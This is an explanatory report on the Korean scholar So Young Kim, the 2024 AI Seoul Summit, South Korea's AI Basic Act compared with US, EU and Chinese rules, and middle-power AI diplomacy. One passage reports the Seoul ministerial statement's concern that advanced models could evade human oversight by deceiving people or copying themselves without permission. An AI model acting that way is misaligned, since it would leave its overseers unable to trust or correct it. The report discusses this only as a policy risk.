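# So Young Kim on international AI governance and Korea's role in it

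## Who is So Young Kim, and what has she said about international AI governance?

So Young Kim (김소영) is a South Korean scholar of science and technology policy. She is a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, and has also headed its International Office. Most of her research is about how governments fund science and train scientists, and a smaller part is about the governance of emerging technologies, including AI. She used to direct a KAIST centre on technology policy and is now a researcher at another KAIST centre, the Global Center for Development and Strategy (G-CODEs), which works on AI governance.

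AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that steer how people build and use AI. It can be national, like South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, or international, like the AI Seoul Summit that South Korea and the UK co-hosted in May 2024.

South Korea is usually called a "middle power" in these discussions, meaning a state that lacks a superpower's weight but can still shape international rules through its industry, diplomacy or coalitions. Dongwoo Kim (2021), in *South Korea as a Fourth Industrial Revolution Middle Power?*, calls the literature on middle powers "nebulous" and finds no consensus on what the term means or even on whether middle powers exist.

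Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation to serve relations between states, and the use of diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible. *Review of the Concept of Science Diplomacy* (2025), a study on the G-CODEs website, explains it in terms of national interest and power, and links its growing importance to technological competition and the second Trump administration.

### Training and posts

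Kim studied international relations before moving into science policy. She took her first two degrees at Seoul National University, then a master's (1999) and a doctorate (2004) at Northwestern University, according to KAST's *So Young KIM*, her member page at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology. GESDA's *So Young Kim*, a biography from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, lists her specialisms at Northwestern as international political economy (roughly, how politics and markets shape each other across borders) and mathematical methods in social science. She worked briefly as a data archivist at the University of Chicago, taught political science at Florida Atlantic University until the end of 2006, and joined KAIST in February 2007.

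Her large projects since then have mostly been about research policy. GESDA's biography of her lists one on choosing strategic areas for basic research, one on measuring the social impact of public research programmes, and a feasibility study for "Kenya KAIST", a science university in Kenya funded by a loan between the Korean and Kenyan governments. She later coordinated the project to set up the university. It is probably the clearest case of science diplomacy in her career, though her biographies describe it as development aid. GESDA's biography also names the journals she has published in, including *International Organization* and *Science and Public Policy*, but mentions no paper on AI.

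She has also served on government committees. Her KAIST profile, *So Young Kim*, lists her as chair of a review committee on spent nuclear fuel and of a science committee of the Presidential Commission on National Integration. Abroad, she has advised the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the World Health Organization, several UN agencies, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the World Economic Forum (WEF). The profile lists the subjects of this advice as science aid and emerging technology governance but gives no dates or titles, so it is hard to tell how much of it concerned AI. KAST records the only dated role, a seat on a WEF Global Future Council from August 2016 to August 2018.

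Kim's post most closely tied to AI was director of the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR). "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the WEF's phrase for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, with AI prominent among them. The phrase caught on in Korea in 2016, the year the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. A timeline in Kim's 2020 slides includes the "AlphaGo Shock", then a KAIST research centre and a presidential committee in 2017, an agreement between President Moon Jae-in and the WEF's founder Klaus Schwab in April 2018, and the opening of KPC4IR in December 2019.

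The centre's job was to study new technologies, try out policy frameworks with the WEF and the Korean government, and brief lawmakers. In one line of its self-description, KAIST's *Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR)*, the centre says it wants national policy "to focus not just on regulation but also promotion". The text is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of Kim's own views, but it does show what kind of institution she ran.

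She still headed KAIST's International Office in late July 2026, when the university's list of senior appointments gave 김소영 the title 국제협력처장 (head of the International Office). Park Hee-beom (2026) in ZDNet Korea and Jung Jong-oh (2026) in iNews24 both published the list. Choongsik Bae took office as KAIST's president on 10 August (Kim Young-jun 2026, *Electronic Times*), and new presidents sometimes reshuffle their teams, so the list doesn't establish whether she kept the post after that.

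### What she has written

Kim's public record on AI governance is thin, consisting of a set of slides, a welcome message, a press quotation and two events. She has made no known statement on the AI Seoul Summit, on the American, European and Chinese approaches to regulation, on middle powers, or on science diplomacy by name. Korean-language lectures, columns or hearings may include relevant statements, but they are hard to trace because her name is common.

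The most substantial item is the set of slides *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic* (Kim, 2020), which Kim presented as director of KPC4IR on 1 December 2020 at an international conference on technologies to combat the pandemic. Her main claim is that COVID-19 had sped up the adoption of new technologies much as the Second World War opened an age of science. She reasons that, with factories, transport and tourism at a standstill, digital tools kept supply chains open, kept people connected and sped up the search for drugs.

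Two of her examples involve AI. One is BlueDot, a platform that combines more than 100 datasets, including air travel and disease surveillance. The other is contact tracing by phone. A phone can estimate its distance from another phone using the strength of the other phone's Bluetooth signal, but the estimate is poor because walls, bodies and the phone's position also affect the signal. Machine learning can improve the estimate by finding patterns in the signal and in data from the phone's other sensors. Kim describes a 2020 open challenge on this problem, involving the US standards agency NIST and MIT, and quotes its case for giving researchers worldwide common tasks, data and measures of success. The quoted argument supports international technical cooperation, but it isn't originally Kim's and it is about Bluetooth.

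The slides' one worked example of regulation is Rwanda's rules for drones, which the government began writing with the WEF in 2017. It chose performance-based regulation, which sets the safety result an operator must achieve and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. The cabinet approved the framework in 2018. Kim reports that by May 2019, drones from the company Zipline were making more than 60% of blood deliveries outside the capital, and new businesses were appearing in crop surveys and infrastructure inspection. She credits Rwanda with "setting a new standard" for access to airspace.

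Kim presents this example under the heading of inclusive growth. It also supports a reading about middle powers, since a small country that did not lead in drone technology wrote rules that others could copy, but Kim does not draw that lesson for Korea or for AI.

On her last slide, Kim asks when technologies matter and answers that the invention of a technology counts less than "how it is used and by whom". This is the closest she comes to a general principle in her record. It suggests governing particular uses and users rather than the technology itself. The slides don't show how far she would apply this to advanced AI models, where much of the international debate concerns what a model can do before anyone deploys it. They contain her claims and examples but little of the reasoning she probably gave in the talk.

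KAIST's *Message from the Head of the Office of Global Initiative*, an undated welcome message that appears with Kim's photograph, does not mention AI. It describes an office that plans overseas campuses, joint research and entrepreneurship education. The stated aim is to make KAIST a "world bridge institute" that shares its experience with both developing and developed countries. This university outreach goal has little to do with the "bridge powers" in a January 2026 report on pooling resources to build advanced AI. KAIST (2026) credits that report to outside collaborators and a team under Kim's colleague Kyung Ryul Park.

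### What she is quoted as saying

Kim's one quotation on AI governance dates from August 2021, when KPC4IR released a guide to AI in healthcare. The centre had made it with the National University of Singapore and Sense about Science, a British charity that promotes the use of evidence. The guide, the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Healthcare Decisions* (2021), lists all three as partners. KAIST billed it as the world's first of its kind. It responded to concern about how quickly hospitals and drug developers had taken up AI during the pandemic. As Kim Bong-su wrote at the time in *Korean Researchers Present World's First AI Medical Research 'Guidelines'*, bias or a dangerous assumption in such a system can kill.

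"We focused on the 'reliability' of AI applications in the healthcare sector," Kim said in the statement that KAIST published, and she tied reliability to good-quality data that represent everyone well. A diagnostic system trained mostly on one group of patients will tend to do worse on others, which is unfair to them. The guide also links unrepresentative data to unfairness, and adds that systems used in treatment decisions have to be accurate. Healthcare IT News' *New guide for AI use in healthcare published in South Korea* includes a slightly fuller version of her remark, in which she expects the technology to meet people's "critical demands for safety and precision in healthcare services". In both versions she says the guide should help developers and the public understand which applications are appropriate.

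The guide also proposes that standards can rise without legislation, because as more people ask its questions, the people in charge come to expect them and practice improves. Kim put her name to the launch, so she presumably found this reasonable, but the wording comes from three institutions. The guide is international mainly because of who made it. It is meant for patients, doctors and policymakers, and Kim's quotation does not address what governments owe one another.

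### What she attended or chaired

By 2026 the events around her had moved much closer to international AI governance, but the reports of them do not quote her.

On 6 and 7 February 2026, KAIST and New York University held a summit in New York on the governance of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. KAIST (2026) calls it an "experimental consensus model", in which three working groups began discussions in December 2025 and 60 participants from universities, companies, government and civil society then met in private to debate and vote on recommendations. About 450 people came to the public discussion on the second day. Staff from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and other companies took part.

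Each working group had its own question:

- **Governance requirements** dealt with what developers and users of AI should have to do, and discussed closer oversight and monitoring of high-risk systems.
- **Institutional architecture** dealt with who should do the overseeing. It looked at the US drug regulator, the US aviation regulator and the review boards that approve research on human subjects. All three can withhold permission before something risky goes ahead, so taking them as models points towards some form of licensing, although KAIST reports only that the group reviewed design principles.
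- **Implementation pathways** looked for tools and company standards that could work now, while international regulation is missing.

The participants agreed on broad principles that few people would oppose. KAIST's *NYU - KAIST AI Summit on Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists strong professional and oversight standards, shared responsibility and accountability, with international human rights as a foundation. Neither KAIST account gives vote counts or the text of a recommendation, so it is difficult to judge whether the consensus method produced more than an ordinary meeting would have.

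*Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit*, an account by a participant, Ryanna, describes a discussion of harms that no single system causes. Current rules classify AI systems one at a time, so several systems that each fall below the high-risk line can together do serious damage for which nobody is accountable. Participants said that neither the EU's AI Act nor Korea's AI Basic Act deals with this. One keynote speaker objected to the word "frontier", saying that it builds competition into the way people describe the technology. Rorry Daniels of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that Western discussions tend to treat AI as a risk to manage, while much of Asia treats it as a "force multiplier" for pressing political and social problems.

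KAIST describes Kim's part in the summit in a single line, which says that she, Kyung Ryul Park and Hyungjun Kim "shared Korea's research achievements in AI governance". It does not specify the research or the session. Park gave the keynote on Korea's AI law and action plan, and So Young Kim is not among the five working group chairs whom KAIST thanks by name. The summit's conclusions are therefore poor evidence of her opinions, even if she voted for them.

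She had a more visible role four months later, on 10 June 2026, when G-CODEs held a forum at KAIST on international cooperation in science and technology. A few weeks earlier, the university had marked the opening of its Center for Science Diplomacy with a separate forum, which KAIST's *Launch of Center for Science Diplomacy* describes. The June meeting followed up one from the year before on how Korea should respond to a changing world order in science. KAIST says the organisers wanted to focus this time on execution: joint research, research security, and training people who can run international projects. Officials from the science and foreign ministries took part, as did a policy officer from the EU's delegation in Seoul and a researcher from NIST.

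Kim chaired the first session, on restructuring cooperation in an era of "techno-geopolitics", in which rivalry between states determines who may share technology with whom. Wonho Yeon of Hyundai Motor Group spoke about strategies for cooperating when governments treat supply chains and technology as security matters. Eun-joo Cho of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics & Trade presented the potential for working with China on physical AI (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines). Inkyoung Sun of the Science and Technology Policy Institute argued for the importance of research security, which means protecting joint research from theft and unwanted transfer. Two KAIST professors joined them for the panel.

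The last two talks are in tension, since the Chinese partnerships that look most promising for Korean industry may also be the ones that security rules make hardest. This is close to the central problem for a country that trades heavily with China and relies on the United States for its defence. Kim is a political economist who runs a university's foreign partnerships, so she was well placed to have a view on it, but KAIST reports only that she was the chair.

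## What did the AI Seoul Summit achieve, and where does Korean law stand between the US, the EU and China?

South Korea's most visible act in international AI governance was co-hosting the AI Seoul Summit with the UK on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments and companies agreed on several documents there, none legally binding. Seven months later, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which binds companies but carries small penalties.

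The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The UK and the US also announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test such models and study their risks. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the Seoul meeting as a smaller follow-up. The leaders met by video, and the ministers met in Seoul the next day. As at Bletchley, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' session.

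### What governments and companies agreed

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and calls for compatible national rules, so that companies don't face contradictory demands. An annex aims to create an international network of safety institutes that would share test methods, datasets and, "as appropriate", information about models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

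Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement the next day. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were among them, but China was not, though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two sources of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to define thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

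Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess its most advanced models for severe risks, define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so, and to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the French summit. Samsung and Naver were the Korean signatories. Zhipu, a Chinese company, also signed, although China did not sign the governments' documents. The commitments' main weakness is that each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

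The Seoul AI Business Pledge is separate from the Frontier Commitments and much vaguer, with no thresholds or deadline. The Korea Times (2024) lists 14 companies behind it, eight of which had also signed the Frontier Commitments. Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the pledge. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), the companies pledge to support safety research, but also to work with small firms, offer internships and build services for vulnerable people.

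The pledge reflects the two goals, innovation and inclusivity, that Korea added to Bletchley's focus on safety. The presidential office told Asia Economy that this wider agenda made the summit significant (*Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*). At a parallel forum, foreign minister Cho Tae-yul argued that Korea was well placed to help write the rules because it produces both AI software and hardware. In his *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (2024), he also warned that differing national rules would burden companies and leave people unsure of their rights.

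Critics said that the new topics diluted what had set Bletchley apart from other AI diplomacy, and CSIS sees some merit in this criticism. Judging by the ministerial statement, the dilution seems mild. The statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and it sets a target date only for the work on risk thresholds. CSIS also counts the network of safety institutes as a substantive result, since Bletchley had only established the idea of such an institute.

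### What came after the summit

Safety got even less attention at the later summits. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that it would be one of five topics in Paris. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the US delegation attacked the EU's approach to regulation as excessive, as Sangchul Park (2026) recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a law review article on the Korean Act. The US and the UK then declined to sign the closing declaration. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, with more emphasis on development and access to the technology. Seoul began this widening of the agenda, but it would probably have happened anyway, because France had its own reasons to discuss investment and infrastructure.

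Most of the large signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, had published a framework by the time of the Paris summit. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework when a profitable model comes close to a threshold, because the commitments let companies withhold commercially sensitive details and do not provide for an outside inspector.

On 27 November 2024, Korea opened the safety institute that President Yoon Suk Yeol had announced at the summit. Its head, Kim Myung-joo, described its first two years to Kim Dong-won (2026) of ZDNet Korea. The institute has evaluated models in the government's programme to build a Korean foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on), taken part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. Kim Myung-joo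 said that a model can score differently on safety when people question it in Korean rather than English, so a foreign test result isn't enough for Korean users. He also wants other countries to accept Korean results, which would spare companies repeated tests.

The institute has no right to examine a model before release and can't block one. Kim Myung-joo said that companies don't ask to be evaluated and that Korea will have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. It has asked the government for a sealed test facility that Korean companies could share, and it plans to open a portal in early 2027 where people can report harm from AI. The Seoul texts left room for these limits, since governments promised to share information about models only where appropriate and companies agreed only to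 "consider" outside evaluations.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it is about promoting AI. In the article list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles support the industry, with measures for training data, start-ups, skilled workers, data centres and expansion abroad. Six articles (31 to 36) contain the main duties for companies.

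The heaviest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists among these areas energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigation with biometric data, hiring, lending, public services and pupil assessment. Providers need plans for managing risk and protecting users, a way to explain results as far as technically feasible, human oversight, and records of all this. They must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's rights, but Sangchul Park notes that they face no sanction if they don't.

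Providers of generative AI have to tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the output as AI-generated. The enforcement decree, which fills in the details of the Act, requires realistic fake images, sound or video to carry a mark that people can recognise. For ordinary output within an app, a logo on the screen is enough.

A third group of duties covers the most advanced systems. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the units of text in its training data and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion units:

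6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

According to Digital Today, a system must reach the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious harm to people's basic rights. The developer of a system that meets all three tests must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Sangchul Park wrote in spring 2026 that no Korean model had reached the compute threshold and that only a few American ones were likely to have done so.

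The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines, though the ministry can still investigate serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Fines can therefore begin in late January 2027 at the earliest.

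### A hiring tool under four sets of rules

Sangchul Park works through a case in which one company develops a hiring system, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it on a job applicant. The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on the developer and the employer, and both have to protect the applicant. The employer must, for example, tell applicants that it is using the system and keep a person in charge of it.

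The Korean Act has a single category of "AI business operator" and mostly protects "users". The science ministry wanted to spare ordinary businesses, so its guidelines treat an employer that uses hiring AI as a user. The developer and the reseller therefore owe their duties to the employer. The system may wrongly reject an applicant, but the applicant gets little protection beyond the optional impact assessment. The guidelines also count hiring AI as high-impact only if it is fully automated, so these duties probably don't apply at all to a tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter to choose from.

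Sangchul Park thinks this is backwards, because the employer can protect itself by contract and the applicant can't. He isn't neutral, since he advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and chaired the group whose draft became a prototype for the government's call to amend the Act. But his reading of the guidelines is detailed, and he accepts that courts, which the guidelines don't bind, could read the statute differently.

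The EU's protection may arrive late. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Under that proposal, an applicant in Paris might wait until December 2027 for protection.

In the US, no general federal AI law covers the tool, though ordinary discrimination law applies. Colorado passed a broad AI law that reaches hiring, then postponed its start to 30 June 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so Colorado's protection is uncertain. China regulates particular applications, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It has no AI rule specifically for hiring, but its data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions.

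### A frontier model under four sets of rules

For a developer of a very large general-purpose model, the comparison looks quite different:

- In the EU, the presumption that a model carries "systemic risk" starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. Its developer has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
- In the US, the states have moved first. California's law on frontier models has applied since January 2026. The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act", lists its requirements as published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
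- In China, the rules follow the service that the public sees. A public chatbot comes under the generative AI measures of 2023, which can require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, and under labelling rules in force since September 2025. Sangchul Park thought a general AI law improbable in spring 2026. In November the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng (November 2026) reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'".
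- In Korea, the developer reports its risk management to the ministry if the model meets all three tests. A foreign developer above certain sizes, such as a million daily users in Korea, also has to appoint a local representative.

Korean law is similar to California's here. Both require developers to manage severe risks and document how they do it, and neither requires permission before release. Sangchul Park traces the Korean duty partly to an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, and to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so in this respect the summit's voluntary language did enter law.

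### Is Korea a middle way?

Korean officials and scholars often describe the Act as a balance. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) distinguishes a European type of law that stresses basic rights from an American type that promotes industry. He finds that Korea mixes the two and leans towards industry.

The two cases support his view of which way Korea leans, but "middle" is too simple. Korea took the structure of its law from the EU, with one statute for all sectors and extra duties for risky uses. It left out the EU's list of banned practices, and its penalties are much smaller. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. For a company with $1 billion in turnover, that is $30 million, or 1,500 times the Korean maximum. Korean law, as the ministry reads it, may offer the rejected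 job applicant less than Colorado's does. China was hardly a model for the Korean law, although both countries require labels on AI-generated content.

Korea's position also came more from domestic bargaining than from a plan to bridge the great powers. According to Sangchul Park, the science ministry wanted authority over a new field, civic groups wanted EU-style rights, and American technology companies pressed for lighter rules. Seoul weighed the companies' demands with its US alliance and trade in mind. Korea also has domestic platforms to protect, such as Naver, which holds about 63% of the search market to Google's 30%. The ministry then narrowed the Act through its decree and guidelines as opinion abroad turned against heavy regulation. The government aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국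 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes regulation as one of twelve fields, under the name "AI regulatory innovation".

### Too much regulation or too little?

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from a pro-innovation think tank in Washington, praises the Act's national strategy and most of its support for industry, but criticizes the duties it imposes. The report argues that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover ordinary software, that labels are easy to remove, that training compute is a poor predictor of harm, and that the rules for high-impact AI reward paperwork over performance. It recommends that ministries set measurable outcomes for each sector and that the safety institute test systems after release.

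ITIF wrote before the ministry finished the decree, which answers part of its criticism. Companies got the grace period ITIF had asked for, the guidelines narrowed the high-impact category, and some products that already have their own safety laws, such as digital medical devices and self-driving cars, received exemptions. ITIF's objection to the compute threshold still has merit, and Sangchul Park makes the related point that models now gain much of their ability from computation after training, which the threshold doesn't count. But developers know a model's training compute before they release it, so the threshold can serve as a simple first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Under ITIF's alternative, the testing institute would depend on companies' goodwill and couldn't test everything it should.

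Others think the ministry has already gone too far to please industry. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the decree delays the law's consequences and shrinks its reach, and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry replies that it kept the duties themselves. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend them and promised flexible enforcement instead, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

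Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the International Association for AI Ethics in Seoul, went further in a December 2026 interview with Park Sang-hyuk (2026) of Pressian, saying that Korea regulates AI less than the US or China and that the Act's penalties are too light. He pointed to American states that restrict what chatbots may show children, New York's ban on AI in elementary and middle schools, and China's compulsory labels on deepfakes. The interview took place after candidates used AI to cheat in November's university entrance exam. The authorities had announced countermeasures only a week before the exam.

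He is right about the penalties, but his wider comparison is less convincing. Korea also requires labels on deepfakes, and it has a general AI law, which neither the US nor China has. His American examples come from states and cities, so they show that some Americans, particularly children, have more protection than Koreans. He acknowledges that some Chinese rules exist to suppress criticism of the government, and those shouldn't count in China's favour. His proposals are fairly moderate: voluntary guidelines first, criminal penalties for clear abuses, and a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister.

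The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) rates 90 countries on whether their AI policies respect democratic values and human rights. In the 2026 edition, Korea fell from the first tier to the second for the first time, while Japan stayed in the first. According to Herald Business, a significant factor in Japan's favour was that it had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first international treaty on AI and human rights. CAIDP urges Korea to sign and ratify the convention, and is still assessing whether Korea in practice has independent oversight and ways for people to contest automated decisions.

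Herald Business warns against reading the change in ranking as a negative verdict, since Korea has just passed a major AI law. That seems fair, because Japan's law is softer than Korea's and has no strong sanctions, so the ranking can't be measuring strictness alone. The criticism about contesting decisions is harder to dismiss, because the rejected applicant in the hiring case has almost no standing under the ministry's guidelines. Signing the convention would be easier than giving applicants real protection, which would probably require amending the Act. The National AI Strategy Committee has already told the ministry to prepare an amendment.

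## What can middle powers and science diplomacy do for AI safety and standards?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI models. Korean law applies to those models only when a developer serves Korean users, and Korea's safety institute can't insist on testing them first. People who want a larger role for middle powers think these countries could achieve more together by agreeing on tests and standards that every developer has to meet. Science diplomacy is one way to reach such agreement, since researchers can sometimes agree on how to measure a risk before their governments agree on what to do about it.

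### The argument for middle powers

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, a forum for governments, AI companies and civil society. In early 2026 Miailhe, in *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*, started from a discussion at Davos in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower AI development. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach. Miailhe expects neither Washington nor Beijing to provide one, and his case for middle powers rests on three premises:

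1. Middle powers can bring rivals together, because other states don't suspect them of seeking dominance. His example is the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which Korea hosted.
2. Their joint market gives their standards weight. Korea, the EU, the UK, India, Brazil and other large markets have billions of users, and he expects AI companies to meet common standards in order to reach them.
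3. Korea holds a strong position in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Miailhe mentions this only in passing, but Emma Chanlett-Avery and Juliet Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in July 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix control roughly 90% of the supply.

Miailhe concludes that coalitions of these countries could agree on shared safety tests, common reporting of serious incidents, and minimum safeguards before deployment. A careful company would then have less reason to fear that a careless one would overtake it. He suggests building the coalitions within APEC and the Global Partnership on AI, a body hosted by the OECD. Sceptics point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, which did not lead to one. Miailhe replies that the letter offered no mechanism for coordinating a pause.

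The AI Seoul Summit is decent evidence that Korea can bring rival countries together, but not that it can bind them to an agreement, since China didn't sign the ministers' statement. The premise that middle powers' markets give them leverage is weaker. Governments have that leverage only if they are willing to keep a popular product out, and Korea softened its own AI law partly under pressure from American companies.

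The chip premise has critics too. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* warns that Korea's industrial strength can ultimately be replaced unless Korean firms also control standards, certification systems and platforms. Withholding memory chips to gain leverage would also put valuable business at risk. Chanlett-Avery and Lee report, for example, a $500 billion deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix covering data centres and next-generation memory.

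### The bridge-power Blueprint

Miailhe also co-wrote a more ambitious plan with 28 others, so the two texts aren't independent support for each other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models jointly. These are countries with real strengths in AI that lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. KAIST, which announced the November 2025 memo the following January, names South Korea, Canada, the UK, Germany and Singapore as examples.

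The Blueprint's authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and academics from Oxford, Munich and Aachen. Kyung Ryul Park is the only author from KAIST. So Young Kim is neither an author nor thanked in it, so the Blueprint is her colleague's work and not evidence of her own position.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They think this leaves other countries to either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier's government can cut off, or avoid those models and fall behind economically and militarily.

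The proposed solution for middle powers is a partnership modeled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Members would contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff in return for access to the resulting models. The partnership would concentrate talent at a few core sites and give appointed leaders enough autonomy to avoid slow votes among governments. It would focus on reliability and new algorithms, where it might compete without matching American spending.

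The memo projects these costs for the leading projects of each year:

| Cost of one project | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The authors use simple extrapolation, multiplying the 2025 training cost by 2.4 each year and the cluster cost by 1.9. The figures exclude salaries, and each covers a single run or cluster, while a leading company may pay for several a year. The authors advise caution and cite a forecast by Amodei of $5–10 billion training runs by 2026, several times their own figure.

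The gap in computing power raises doubts about whether this is feasible. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the US had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a fourteenth of the US total of 1,079,000. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if American capacity stayed the same, but it will grow. The memo's figure on talent is also weaker evidence than it seems. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the US and China, but that includes anyone born elsewhere who now works in California.

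So pooling resources could probably produce a strong model, but keeping up with the frontier year after year looks much harder. The paper partly concedes this, saying that significantly more investment is probably necessary and that the partnership would be useful even if it fell short. The partnership would also run largely on American chips, so its members would swap one dependency for a less immediate one.

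The Blueprint is also in some tension with Miailhe's article, which calls for slowing the race that the Blueprint proposes to enter. The two are compatible only if a responsible competitor leads the others to adopt better practices. The Blueprint expects this to happen through competition for researchers who care about safety. That might work, but another well-funded competitor could equally make everyone hurry.

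### Is Korea aligned or hedging?

Korea's credibility as a convener depends partly on how close it already is to Washington. In *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) argue that Korea is aligning with the United States to gain leverage. They say Korea makes itself hard to replace in the American supply chain and can then bargain for security commitments and access to technology. They explicitly reject the idea that Seoul is being strategically ambiguous.

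Their main evidence is an October 2025 agreement in which Korea and the United States promised to cooperate on AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Korea is also developing its own models, under strict rules about where their components come from. Naver was eliminated from the national competition because its entry used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Draudt-Véjares and Lee warn that a Korea committed to American systems would have few alternatives if Washington withdrew or demanded more in return.

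Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She studies "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technology and flexibility to deal with both superpowers. She places Korea among them and calls its strategy "delay and hedging". More than half of Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the US, so an early and irreversible choice between the two could do it serious harm. When the US restricted chip equipment for China from 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave Korea more time, though in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.

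Tran also argues that such states could matter for safety. Even developers can't fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, so trust has to come from audits, certificates and disclosure rules. The superpowers won't readily accept each other's audits, so a technically competent third country could have a role. She notes that she is describing what a state's position makes possible, not necessarily a deliberate government plan.

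Tran's account fits the chip factories well. For AI models and standards, Draudt-Véjares and Lee seem more accurate, since Korea has formally agreed to cooperate with one side. That makes Korea less convincing as a neutral auditor, but more likely to have some say in what American companies do.

### The Mythos 5 export control

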